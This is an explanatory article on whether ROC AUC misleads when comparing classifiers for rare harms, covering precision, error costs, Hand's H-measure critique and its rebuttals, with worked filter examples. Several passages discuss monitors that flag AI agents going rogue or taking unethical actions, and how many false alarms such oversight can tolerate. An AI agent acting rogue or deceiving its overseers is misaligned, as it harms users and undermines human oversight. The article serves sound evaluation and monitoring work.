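# Does ROC AUC mislead about classifiers for rare harms, and does the H measure correct it?

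## What does ROC AUC measure, and what must a classifier for rare harm do?

A binary classifier sorts items into two classes. In content moderation and the monitoring of AI systems, the classes are harmful items, which the classifier should flag, and harmless items, which it should not. An item may be a social media post, a request to a chatbot, or the record of what an AI agent did during a task. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC, or just AUC) is one of the most common single numbers for comparing such classifiers. It is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses at random and 1 for one that separates the classes perfectly.

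Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the ROC curve from post-war work on radar signals through experimental psychology and radiology to machine learning, where a 1989 paper proposed it. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two, the most common measure was accuracy (the share of cases classified correctly), followed by AUC. At the third, which covers health, AUC was the most common.

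### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers give each item a score, with higher scores for items that look more harmful. Someone chooses a threshold t, and the classifier flags every item that scores above t. It makes an error when it lets a harmful item through (a miss) or flags a harmless one (a false alarm). The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, so 1 − TPR is the share it misses. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The operating point is the threshold in use, together with the TPR and FPR it gives.

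Someone who opens a flagged item wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this item is harmful. That is the precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it depends on how common harm is to begin with. Write π1 for the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, and π0 = 1 − π1 for the harmless share. Correct flags make up π1·TPR of all items and false alarms π0·FPR, so

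precision = π1·TPR / (π1·TPR + π0·FPR).

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that go rogue, has a worked case. Its best detector, a language model acting as judge, has a TPR of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%, and 8.1% of the test items are rogue. The precision is then about 60%. Many harms are much rarer than that. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets representative of one day on Twitter, and estimated that 0.29% were hateful and 0.025% violently so. With the TPR and FPR of the *StepShield* judge, precision would be a little under 5% for hateful tweets and about 0.4% for violently hateful ones. (This is why some researchers prefer AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against TPR.)

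### The ROC curve and the area under it

The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold, from the top of the score range to the bottom. It starts at (0,0), where the classifier flags nothing, and ends at (1,1), where it flags everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal between those points. AUC is the area under the curve.

The area is also the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item outscores a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. If we set the threshold at the score of a random harmless item, the TPR is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher. Because the harmless item was chosen at random, the FPR at that threshold is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of a correct ranking is therefore the TPR averaged evenly over all values of the FPR, which is the area. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009), which proposed the H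 measure as a replacement for AUC, gives both interpretations. The average is the more useful one for rare harms because it shows that AUC counts performance at an FPR of 60% as heavily as performance at 0.1%.

Suppose that 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, so π1 = 0.001, and that two filters each score every message as either high or low. Each filter's ROC curve then has a single corner between its end points. The corner is at an FPR of 0.001 and a TPR of 0.60 for filter A, and at an FPR of 0.05 and a TPR of 0.95 for filter B. Flagging a random fraction of the messages that share a score gives the points on the straight lines between the corner and the end points. The area under a curve with one corner is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, which is 0.7995 for A and 0.95 for B.

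| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| ROC corners (FPR, TPR) | (0,0), (0.001, 0.60), (1,1) | (0,0), (0.05, 0.95), (1,1) |
| AUC | about 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Harmful messages caught | 600 | 950 |
| Harmful messages missed | 400 | 50 |
| False alarms | 999 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 37.5% | 1.9% |

B has a much higher AUC than A, but it is far less clear that anyone should want B, because it finds 350 more harmful messages while raising 48,951 more false alarms. A has the higher TPR until the curves cross at an FPR of about 3.2%. B has the higher TPR over the remaining 97% of the horizontal axis, and AUC weights the whole axis evenly. Most of B's lead comes from settings at which a filter would flag tens or hundreds of thousands of harmless messages.

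### What the errors cost

Choosing between the filters requires a view on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Let the miss ratio R be the number of false alarms that one missed harm is worth. For formulas it is handier to scale the costs of one false alarm and one miss so that they sum to 1, and to call the false alarm's part the cost share c. Then R = (1 − c)/c, and c = 1/(1 + R). If the two errors are equally bad, c is 0.5; if a miss is worth 99 false alarms, c is 0.01. The average loss per item at threshold t is

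L(c; t) = c·π0·FPR + (1 − c)·π1·(1 − TPR),

with both rates taken at t. The product π0·FPR is the share of all items that are false alarms, each at a price of c, and π1·(1 − TPR) is the share that are misses, each at 1 − c. Hand uses this loss, and Flores and colleagues use it under the name of regret.

The formula assigns no cost to correct decisions, but it still works when a person has to read every flagged message. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) showed that any sensible table of four costs leads to the same decisions as a simpler table with one relative cost. Suppose that reading a flagged message costs a dollar and a miss does 500 dollars of damage. A correct flag also costs a dollar, so a miss costs 499 dollars more than catching the message would have. That makes R = 499 and c = 1/500. A more serious simplification is that every miss costs the same. Elkan's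 example of costs that vary is card fraud, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment. For a hate-speech filter, missing a call for mass violence is worse than missing a slur.

Accuracy corresponds to c = 0.5. In the example, it ranks a useless filter that never flags anything above both A and B. That filter makes 1,000 errors and is 99.9% accurate, while A makes 1,399 errors and B makes 50,000.

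If the scores are calibrated, each score equals the actual share of harmful items among those that receive it, so 2% of the messages that score 0.02 are harmful. An item with score s is then harmless with probability 1 − s. Flagging a harmless item incurs a loss of c, and missing a harmful one incurs a loss of 1 − c, so the expected loss is c(1 − s) for flagging the item and (1 − c)s for leaving it alone. Flagging has the lower expected loss when c(1 − s) < (1 − c)s, which simplifies to s > c, so the threshold that minimizes expected loss is c.

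Flores and colleagues derive the same result from the loss formula. Setting the loss's derivative with respect to t to zero gives c·π0·f0(t) = (1 − c)·π1·f1(t), where f0 and f1 are the score densities of harmless and harmful items. So the share of harmful items among those scoring exactly t must equal c. For a calibrated score that share is t, so t = c.

For severe harms, the rule leads to surprisingly low thresholds. If a miss is as bad as 999 false alarms, the filter should flag anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and this policy can be right even if most of its flags are wrong. The rule also needs calibrated scores, but AUC doesn't measure calibration, because any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves it unchanged. If the scores are uncalibrated, the operator has to use labelled data to find the threshold that minimizes the total harm from errors,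 which amounts to recalibrating the scores.

If one miss is as bad as R false alarms, the total loss, counted in false alarms, is 999 + 400R for filter A and 49,950 + 50R for filter B. B has the lower loss only if R is above about 140 (a cost share below about 0.0071). Flagging nothing has a loss of 1,000R, and flagging everything has a loss of 999,000. Of the four policies, flagging nothing has the lowest loss up to an R of about 1.7, A from there to about 140, B from there to about 19,000, and flagging everything above that.

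At R = 50, filter B produces a total loss of 52,450, compared with 20,999 for A and 50,000 for no filter at all. A filter with an AUC of 0.95 can therefore do worse than no filter when it runs at the corner of its ROC curve. At R = 1,000, B does better than A, with a loss of 99,950 against 400,999. Whether a missed harm is as bad as 140 false alarms surely depends on the harm. A missed insult probably isn't, but missing working instructions for a chemical weapon is far worse. The AUCs are 0.80 for A and 0.95 for B in either case, because no one enters a value of R when computing them. Hand objects, however, that AUC does weigh the two errors implicitly, and differently for each classifier.

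### Blocking, queues and alerts

What a false alarm costs, and whether anyone is free to choose the threshold at all, depends on what happens after a flag.

Automatic blocking acts on a flag before anyone has reviewed it, so a false alarm blocks a user who did nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run during a conversation and can steer the model's response or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. It lists limiting enforcement on benign content among the engineering difficulties. The company's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gives ransomware development as an example of what its filters block. Defensive security work can look a lot like an attack, so Anthropic also runs a programme, with three access tiers since October 2026, that lets verified professionals work with fewer interruptions. In the loss formula,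 vetting a user lowers the probability that a given request is harmful, and blocking an expert's real work increases the loss from a false alarm.

Blocking one message does not limit how many others a filter can block, so the rule "flag if s > c" applies directly, and the filter's performance near that threshold is what matters. Tonneau and colleagues found that for hate speech, no threshold gave both high precision and a high TPR in any of the eight languages they studied. They also asked GPT-5.1 for a verdict instead of a score, and it reached a high TPR only with very low precision.

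The same scores did far better at ordering a review queue. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top-scoring 3.2%. Moderators read the K highest-scoring items in a queue, where K depends on the number of moderators. The K-th item's score sets the threshold, so c doesn't affect it, though c should affect how many moderators the platform hires. Only the order of the scores matters, not their calibration. The workload is still heavy. *HateDay* (2024), which also used tweets representative of a single day, found that reviewing 1% of all tweets would catch 20–40% of the hate in most languages, and that catching more than 80% would require reviewing at least 10%.

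Whether filter A or B catches more harmful messages depends on K. If moderators can read 1,600 of the million messages, A's queue contains about 600 harmful ones and B's about 30, because B's 50,900 high-scoring messages are in no particular order. If they can read 50,900, B's queue contains all 950 harmful messages that B catches, and A's contains about 620. The two filters catch the same number when K is near 33,000, or 3.3% of the traffic.

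AUC fits this kind of use best. Flores and colleagues recommend precision or TPR among the top K when K is known in advance, and ranking measures such as AUC when it is not. Hand shows that if every queue size, from nothing to the entire traffic, is equally likely, the expected share of harmful items caught is π0·AUC + π1/2, which is nearly AUC itself when harms are rare. B's higher AUC is therefore a real advantage for a platform whose moderators are as likely to read 90% of messages as 1%, though it is hard to think of such a platform. A is the better filter for any team that reads fewer than 33,000 of the million messages.

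A monitor that raises alerts shares features with both arrangements. The operator fixes a threshold in advance, as in blocking, but a person usually reviews what the monitor flags. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of its developer documentation, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously and can stop a conversation. A flag in that system means that the actions need review, and does not establish that the agent departed from its instructions. A false alarm may take only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. A correct alert may also be worth less than a correct block, since the agent may have finished the harmful action before the monitor identifies it. Both misclassification costs therefore differ from those in blocking, so the same classifier can need a different c as a monitor than as a filter.

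Alerts increase with traffic, though, usually without a matching increase in reviewers. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) warns that too many false alarms overwhelm human oversight. Some correct flags also add to reviewers' work without preventing harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that monitors flag a large share of users whose harmful request the model was about to decline anyway.

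The tolerable FPR can be very low. In March 2026 SecurityBrief New Zealand reported on a monitor that OpenAI had run for five months over tens of millions of internal coding sessions. About 1,000 sessions, at most one in ten thousand, triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. On the same traffic, filter A's FPR of 0.1% would have produced at least ten thousand false alarms, and filter B's 5% at least half a million.

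*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict an AI agent's unethical actions before the agent takes them. Under a standard the paper describes as lenient, a monitor should miss at most 25% of bad cases and have a precision of at least 70% at a base rate of 8%. None of the models evaluated met both conditions. By the precision formula, a monitor that just meets them has an FPR of about 2.8%. At the million messages' base rate of 0.1%, the same TPR and precision would require an FPR of about 0.03%, a third of filter A's.

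## Why is AUC said to weigh errors differently for each classifier, and is that right?

Hand's argument concerns an operator who has to choose between classifiers before knowing the cost share c. *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) mentions medical tests, where the harm from a wrong diagnosis depends on the treatments a clinic can offer, and credit scoring, where the acceptable risk changes with interest rates. A company that sells one misuse filter to many platforms is in a similar position. Such an operator can still average the loss over the values of c that might apply, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Hand showed that comparing classifiers by AUC is equivalent to comparing averages of this kind, but with each classifier's weights determined by its own scores.

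### From average loss to AUC

The derivation is shortest for calibrated scores. Let F0(t) and F1(t) be the shares of harmless and harmful items that score t or less. The FPR at threshold t is then 1 − F0(t), and the share of harmful items missed is F1(t). With calibrated scores the best threshold for a cost share of c is c itself, so the lowest loss an operator can achieve at c is

Lmin(c) = c·π0·(1 − F0(c)) + (1 − c)·π1·F1(c).

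The severity distribution w(c) gives the weight of each cost share, and the average minimum loss is

L = ∫ Lmin(c)·w(c) dc.

Now write f = π0·f0 + π1·f1 for the density of the scores of all items, harmless and harmful together. Among the items that score exactly c, a share π1·f1(c)/f(c) is harmful, and calibration makes that share equal to c. The harmless share, π0·f0(c)/f(c), is 1 − c. Putting these expressions in place of c and 1 − c gives

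L = π0·π1 ∫ [f1(c)·(1 − F0(c)) + f0(c)·F1(c)] · w(c)/f(c) dc.

Up to this point w could be anything. If w happens to be f, the fraction at the end equals 1 and drops out. The integral of f1·(1 − F0) is the chance that a random harmless item outscores a random harmful one, which is 1 − AUC. The integral of f0·F1 is the same chance, starting from the harmless item instead of the harmful one. Therefore

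L = 2·π0·π1·(1 − AUC).

The base rate is the same for every classifier tested on the same data, so the classifier with the highest AUC has the lowest L. But f differs between classifiers. Flores and colleagues write AUC as a rescaled average of losses, where each loss is the lowest the classifier can achieve when the cost share c equals the score of a randomly drawn item. A classifier's loss at c = 0.3 therefore counts heavily if it gives many items a score of 0.3, and not at all if it gives no item that score.

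Hand calls AUC "fundamentally incoherent in terms of misclassification costs". How much worse it is to miss a threat than to block a joke depends on the messages, not on whether a neural network or a logistic regression classifies them. Hand and Anagnostopoulos credit Hilden with noticing the problem earlier, in a 1991 article in *Medical Decision Making* that they did not know of in 2009. In 2005, Hand had suggested averaging over one fixed distribution of thresholds for all classifiers, but this did not solve the problem, because the same threshold on two classifiers' scores can correspond to two different cost shares.

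The result holds even if the scores are uncalibrated, with c as the actual share of harmful items at each score and w as the distribution of those shares. But it requires a ROC curve that never falls below the straight line between two of its points. Where the curve does fall below such a line, no threshold on that stretch is best for any c, and Hand replaces the stretch with the line. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, point out that the theorem is therefore, strictly, about the area under the straightened curve, which is at least as large as AUC. A straightened curve from test data consists of line segments, each corresponding to a single value of c. The implied severity distribution therefore puts all its weight on isolated values of c, and Hand thinks almost nobody's beliefs about severity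 would take that form.

### What filters A and B imply

Each filter in the earlier example has only two spikes because it gives only two scores. The calibrated version of each score is the share of messages with that score that are harmful.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the high score | 0.16% | 5.1% |
| Cost share c there | 0.375 | 0.0187 |
| Miss ratio R there | 1.7 | 53 |
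| Weight on the low score | 99.84% | 94.9% |
| Cost share c there | 0.0004 | 0.00005 |
| Miss ratio R there | about 2,500 | about 19,000 |
| Average cost share | 0.001 | 0.001 |

So filter A's AUC reflects almost only its loss when one miss is as bad as 2,500 false alarms, while filter B's reflects its loss when one miss is as bad as 19,000 false alarms and, to a small extent, when it is as bad as 53. Someone comparing two filters for the same platform would not weigh their errors so differently.

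The miss ratios in the table are also break-even points. At R = 1.7, using filter A at its corner is exactly as good as flagging nothing, and at R = 2,500 it is exactly as good as flagging everything. Between those ratios, A beats both policies, so someone might want to use it, but none of AUC's weight falls in that range. The filter's quality affects its AUC only by determining where the two break-even points are.

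The average cost share is 0.001 for both filters, and this is no coincidence. Calibrated scores always average to the base rate, so the implied severity distribution always has a mean of π1. Only its spread varies. In fact, for calibrated scores, AUC is a measure of that spread. An item with score q adds the smaller of c(1 − q) and (1 − c)q to the minimum loss, which is the same as min(c, q) − cq. Averaging over items, and over values of c drawn from the same scores, gives

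AUC = 1/2 + D/(4·π0·π1),

where D is the average gap between the scores of two randomly drawn items. D is about 0.0012 for A and 0.0018 for B. A useless classifier gives every item a score of π1, so all its weight lies at c = π1. A perfect one gives only scores of 0 and 1, so all its weight lies at the two extremes, where one of the two errors costs nothing. The better the classifier separates the classes, the more extreme the severities at which AUC evaluates it.

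The next table gives each filter's average minimum loss per million messages when both are evaluated under the same weights. The costs of one false alarm and one miss sum to 1.

| | Loss of filter A | Loss of filter B |
|---|---|---|
| With A's weights | 401 | 71 |
| With B's weights | 71 | 100 |

With A's weights, B is much better, because nearly all the weight is at R = 2,500, well inside the range where B has the lower loss. A is better with B's weights, because the filters tie at R = 19,000, where both operators may as well flag everything, and A has the lower loss at R = 53, which has a small weight. Ranking by AUC compares the 401 in the first row with the 100 in the second. Each number is a legitimate average loss, but the two rest on different assumptions about how bad a miss is.

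No severity distribution that is the same for every classifier can reproduce the ranking by AUC. Suppose two filters have equal AUCs but different distributions of calibrated scores, and we combine them by sending each message to one of them at random. Under any fixed severity distribution, the combination's loss is the average of the two filters' losses. If ranking by loss matched ranking by AUC, the two filters would have equal losses, so the combination would have the same loss and therefore the same AUC. But its AUC is always higher than theirs, because drawing scores from two different distributions widens the average gap between scores. Combining A and B this way gives an AUC of about 0.92, well above the midpoint of 0.80 and 0.95.

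This doesn't affect the choice between two classifiers if one ROC curve lies above the other everywhere. The classifier with the higher curve then has the lower loss at every cost share, so it is the better choice under any severity distribution, and it also has the higher AUC. Hand expects this to be unusual because people mostly compare similar classifiers, and he cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues in which one classifier dominated the rest on only one of ten datasets. When the curves cross, the ranking by AUC may be right or wrong, and the operator can't tell which from AUC alone.

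### The same objection without costs

Some people who use AUC never think about costs, and might feel that the argument doesn't concern them. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...?*, have a version for them. Suppose that the scores are calibrated, that nobody has chosen the threshold t yet, and that the measure of success is plain accuracy, averaged over the thresholds someone might choose. If the distribution of those thresholds is the classifier's own score distribution f, the average accuracy is

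π0²/2 + π1²/2 + 2·π0·π1·AUC.

This is again AUC, rescaled and with a constant added, and the distribution still changes with the classifier. Because the scores are probabilities, a threshold of 0.9 means flagging whatever is at least 90% likely to be harmful, whichever classifier is used. Hand and Anagnostopoulos argue that it would be irrational to think this threshold a likely choice with logistic regression and an unlikely one with a random forest.

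They conclude that the incoherence is a basic property of AUC and has nothing to do with costs. That seems a little too strong, because the argument needs a reason to use the same probability threshold for every classifier. A rule can supply one, such as a platform's promise to remove a post only if it is at least 90% likely to break the law. Without such a rule, the usual reason to prefer one probability threshold to another is the cost of the errors, so the argument depends on costs again, as Hand's did. The argument does still apply to operators who have a fixed standard of proof and no view on costs.

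The formula also gives odd results for rare harms. At a base rate of 0.1%, a useless classifier has an average accuracy of 50.0% and a perfect one 50.1%. This is because a threshold drawn from the classifier's own scores flags, on average, half of all messages, however good the classifier is.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection with a different argument. It shows that the AUC of a calibrated classifier is its accuracy averaged over different base rates, as if it were used on populations where the condition is more or less common. That average could be useful for assessing a medical test, or a filter that will run on several platforms. But the classifier's own scores determine how much each base rate counts, so two models trained on the same data are evaluated over different sets of populations.

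### The reply: thresholds need not be optimal

Flach and colleagues accept Hand's derivation but reject his assumption that the operator, on learning c, will use the best threshold for it. They think this is too optimistic, because the operator may know nothing about ROC curves, and even one who does has to find the threshold on one set of data and use it on another, where a different threshold may be best. They think Hand gets odd weights that depend on the classifier only because he limits himself to optimal thresholds.

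Their alternative is to draw the threshold and the cost share separately. The cost share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The threshold is the score of an item drawn at random from the data. In the scale used here, their theorem is that

expected loss = π0·π1·(1 − AUC) + (π0² + π1²)/4.

(Their own formula is twice this, because they scale the two costs to sum to 2.) Since the threshold does not depend on c, and c averages 1/2, the expected loss is half the expected error rate. Averaging the error rate over thresholds set at the scores of random items then gives a term in AUC plus a constant. AUC is therefore coherent, because the distributions over cost shares and items are both uniform and do not depend on the classifier.

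Hand and Anagnostopoulos published this same equation two years later as a criticism. Expected loss in the theorem is half of one minus their average accuracy. The two groups agree on the mathematics but disagree on what it means for two classifiers to face the same thresholds. Flach and colleagues consider the thresholds the same if each item is equally likely to supply one. Hand and Anagnostopoulos require them to be the same probabilities, which random selection doesn't ensure because a random item's score is a different probability in each classifier.

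The theorem shows that AUC is coherent, but only if we assume an operator who, very strangely, picks the threshold at random. Flach and colleagues give an example with five items in perfect order. Only one of the six possible thresholds is right, and with equal weight on the two classes the expected loss over all six is 7/24, compared with 1/2 for flagging everything. Picking at random does far more damage when harms are rare. For the million messages, the expected loss is about 249,700 with filter A, 249,550 with filter B and 249,500 with a perfect filter. An operator who ignored the filters and flagged nothing would have an expected loss of 500.

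Hand and Anagnostopoulos make a related point in the *Notes*. If the threshold doesn't depend on c, the severity distribution affects the expected loss only through the average of c. But then the operator has no reason to draw the threshold at random, because a single threshold minimizes the expected loss. With a uniform c and calibrated scores, that threshold is 1/2. No message scores above 0.375 with filter A or above 0.019 with filter B, so for both filters the best threshold flags nothing, and the loss is the 500 just mentioned.

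Flach and colleagues are surely right that operators often miss the best threshold. But an operator who aims for a threshold of 0.01 with poorly calibrated scores might end up at 0.005 or 0.03. Only an enormous mistake would put the threshold at the score of a typical harmless message. A realistic model of imperfect operators would put most of the weight near the best threshold for each c, and the result would not be AUC.

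### How the operator sets the threshold

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, turned the reply into a general theory. They use the term "threshold choice method" for any rule that converts knowledge about costs into a threshold. Calculating the expected loss for a set of scores requires both a severity distribution and a threshold choice method. They worked out which familiar measure corresponds to which method when c is uniformly distributed.

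| How the operator sets the threshold | Measure that corresponds to expected loss |
|---|---|
| At one fixed score, whatever c is | Accuracy |
| At a random score between 0 and 1 | Mean absolute error of the scores |
| At a score equal to c | Brier score (mean squared error of the scores) |
| So as to flag a random share of items | AUC |
| So as to flag a share 1 − c of items | AUC |
| At the best threshold for c | The part of the Brier score that perfect recalibration cannot remove |

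The last row is Hand's case, and the H measure belongs there too, with a different severity distribution in place of the uniform one.

In one example from the paper, the rule for setting the threshold changes which model has the lower expected loss. A naive Bayes model has an AUC of 0.79 and a decision tree 0.67, but the tree has the better Brier score, 0.23 against 0.33 (lower is better). If the operator sets the threshold equal to c, the tree has the lower expected loss, because its scores are closer to real probabilities. If the operator uses only the order of the scores and flags a share 1 − c of the items, naive Bayes has the lower loss, 0.19 against 0.25. With the best threshold for each c, naive Bayes again has the lower loss, 0.10 against 0.21. Naive Bayes ranks the items well, but its scores are poor estimates of probability, so whether it is the better model depends on whether someone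 will recalibrate it.

AUC appears twice in the table. One row is for flagging a random share of items. For large datasets, this is the same as using a random item's score as the threshold, so the row restates the 2011 theorem. The paper extends the theorem from a uniform c to any severity distribution and thanks Hand for this generalization. It also concedes that an operator would hardly ever have so little information that they would flag a random share.

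The rule of flagging a share 1 − c looks more sensible, because the operator flags more items when a miss is worse compared with a false alarm. *Technical Note: Towards ROC Curves in Cost Space* (2011) gives an example in which the rule is only moderately wrong, moving to the next operating point at a cost share of 0.36 instead of the optimal 0.25. The rule does much worse when harms are rare. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, c is 0.01 and the rule flags 99% of all traffic, even if only one message in a thousand is harmful. If c is uniformly distributed, the expected loss for the million messages is about 166,000 with either filter, still hundreds of times the loss from flagging nothing.

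There is a variant that avoids this, and it is probably the best case for AUC as a measure of loss. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also describe the operator's situation by a quantity they call skew,

z = c·π0 / (c·π0 + (1 − c)·π1),

which takes the base rate into account. In the variant, z is uniform instead of c, and the operator sets the flagged share to 1 − z, counting harmful and harmless items as if they were equally common. Expected loss is again AUC with a constant and a rescaling. On a scale where flagging everything has an expected loss of 0.5, filter A has 0.18 and filter B 0.11. An operator who knew z but had no filter, and chose between flagging everything and nothing, would have 0.25, so both filters now come out as useful.

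The variant assumes that rarer harms are more severe. A uniform z makes R equally likely to be above or below π0/π1, which is 999 for the million messages. If harms were ten times rarer, a typical miss would have to be worth ten times as many false alarms. For an operator who believes something like this, B is much the better filter, both with the best thresholds and with this rule. The variant doesn't help an operator who thinks a miss is worth 50 false alarms, because about 88% of its weight lies at miss ratios above 140, where B does better.

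The dispute became milder over time. *Threshold Choice Methods*, the 2011 preprint of Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri's 2012 paper, listed a "vindication" of AUC "contrary to recent claims" among its contributions. In the published list, Hand's objection applies only to optimal thresholds, and readers were wrong to conclude that AUC is fundamentally flawed. Hand's own use of the word "fundamentally" may have contributed to that conclusion. Hand and Anagnostopoulos, in the *Notes*, accept that AUC has a coherent interpretation and write that it is certainly coherent as a measure of how well the scores separate the classes. They still deny that the assumption behind the interpretation suits most real problems.

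### Queues of unknown length

Both sides agree on one situation in which AUC treats all classifiers alike. Sometimes an outside constraint fixes the share of items to flag, as when a bank can investigate only so many transactions. The threshold then has to differ between classifiers, and there is nothing irrational in that. Hand and Anagnostopoulos note in their 2013 paper that two classifiers may both give an item a 91% probability of being harmful, but only one may flag it, because the other gives enough items an even higher probability. If the share is still unknown when the operator compares classifiers, the operator can average each classifier's TPR over the possible shares, using the same distribution for all of them. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, ranking classifiers by average TPR gives the same order as ranking them by AUC, as Hand's formula for queues of unknown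 size implies.

The averaging is coherent, but the distribution poorly describes any review team because it puts half of the weight on flagging more than half of all traffic. Across all shares, filter B would flag an average of 500,000 of the million messages, of which about 950 are harmful. Hand and Anagnostopoulos use the example of Stoneman syndrome, which affects about one person in two million. Nobody who screens for it wants to send 90% of the population for further tests. They add that the assumption is worse because people who report AUC usually don't know they are making it.

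Operators usually know too much for the uniform distribution to represent their uncertainty. A platform may not know whether its moderators will read 0.1% or 1% of messages next year, but it knows they won't read 60%. The next table therefore uses a uniform distribution that stops at the longest queue the platform considers possible.

| Longest possible queue | Average share of harmful messages caught by A | By B |
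|---|---|---|
| 1% of traffic | 55% | 9% |
| 5% of traffic | 60% | 47% |
| 10% of traffic | 61% | 71% |
| 100% of traffic | 80% | 95% |

The ranking changes when the longest possible queue is about 7% of traffic, or 70,000 of the million messages. A platform that will never review that much should prefer A, although A has the lower AUC. The exception therefore answers Hand's charge that AUC is incoherent, but it doesn't make AUC a good guide. Hand and Anagnostopoulos call AUC "incoherent" if the threshold is a probability and "inappropriate" if it is a share.

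### Which reading fits which use

Flores and colleagues sort measures by two features of the decision. One is whether the operator can decide about each item independently or has a fixed number of flags to assign. The other is whether the operator already knows the threshold, or the number of flags, when choosing the model.

| | Each item decided on its own | Fixed number of flags |
|---|---|---|
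| Threshold or number still uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUC, AUPRC |
| Threshold or number known | Net benefit, accuracy | Precision or TPR among the top K |

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Net benefit is the value of the correct flags minus the harm from the false alarms at one threshold. Flores and colleagues think most real uses belong in the top left cell, where operators decide item by item and don't yet know the threshold. Measures from that cell appeared in fewer than 15% of the conference papers they reviewed. Flores and colleagues write that when people use AUC for such decisions, a model trained to predict outcomes also determines how much each type of error counts.

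The table is a good first guide, but AUC belongs in the top right cell only if K could be almost any number up to the total traffic, which is practically never the case for rare harms.

Automatic blocking falls in the left column. The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and that comparison is the same whichever filter the operator buys, so Hand's objection applies in full. A higher AUC is a safe reason to prefer a filter only if its ROC curve is higher throughout the range of thresholds the operator might use.

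A review queue with a fixed staff falls in the right column. If the platform doesn't yet know how many items its moderators will read, averaging over the plausible queue lengths is reasonable. AUC is that average only if the platform has no idea at all how many items they will read.

Monitors that raise alerts can fall in either column. If the operator can hire more reviewers when alerts increase, each alert has a price and the monitor is like a blocking filter. Often, though, the operator starts by limiting false alarms, for example to one per thousand harmless sessions. This limit fixes the FPR. AUC weighs all FPR values equally for every monitor, so reading it as an average over FPRs is as coherent as the reading for queues, but even less realistic. The OpenAI monitor that sent at most one in ten thousand coding sessions to reviewers had an FPR of roughly 0.01% or less, and only 0.01%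 of the weight in AUC lies in that range.

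## Does the rarity of the harm itself make AUC misleading?

The rarity of harm is a weaker argument against AUC than it seems, and an even weaker one for AUPRC, the usual replacement. When harm is rare, a filter can have a low FPR and still raise many false alarms. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, calls AUC potentially deceptive for this reason. The complaint that AUC looks too good when harm is rare is more familiar than Hand's objection, which would stand even if half of all messages were harmful, because it concerns how AUC weighs the two errors for different classifiers.

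### One operating point, three base rates

The TPR is the share of harmful items that a filter flags, and the FPR is the share of harmless items it flags, so neither depends on how common harm is. If a platform's harmless traffic grows tenfold and the new messages resemble the old ones, filter A raises ten times as many false alarms, but its FPR is still 0.1%, and its ROC curve and AUC stay the same. The next table shows filter A at the corner of its curve for a million messages, with filter B's precision for comparison.

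| Base rate | Correct flags by A | False alarms by A | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300,000 | 500 | 99.8% | 95% |
| 1% | 6,000 | 990 | 86% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.2% |

In every row, the AUC is 0.80 for A and 0.95 for B.

The precision formula is easier to apply here in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (π1/π0) · (TPR/FPR).

Half of the flags are right when TPR/FPR equals π0/π1, which is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 9,999 at 0.01%. TPR/FPR is 600 for filter A and 19 for B. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this relation to the tools US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a tool needs a ratio of about 32 for half of its "high risk" labels to be right. Published evidence suggests ratios of 2 to 6, so at best about 16% of the labels are right.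 Recalibrating the scores doesn't help, because it leaves the TPR and FPR at each operating point unchanged.

Hand has also made the point about rarity, separately from his objection to AUC. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) describes a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate.

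### Does rarity inflate AUC?

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, wrote that ROC curves can give "an overly optimistic view" of an algorithm when one class is much larger than the other, because a large change in the number of false alarms may barely change the false positive rate.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that rarity does not itself make AUC misleading. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 items, with one class 1 item for every 1, 9 or 99 class 0 items, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUC was the same at all three ratios, while its AUPRC changed drastically. In another simulation, a single point on the ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 at 1:9 and 0.39 at 1:99.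 They conclude that AUC looks inflated only to people who treat precision as the truth about a classifier, when precision describes the classifier on one particular mix of items.

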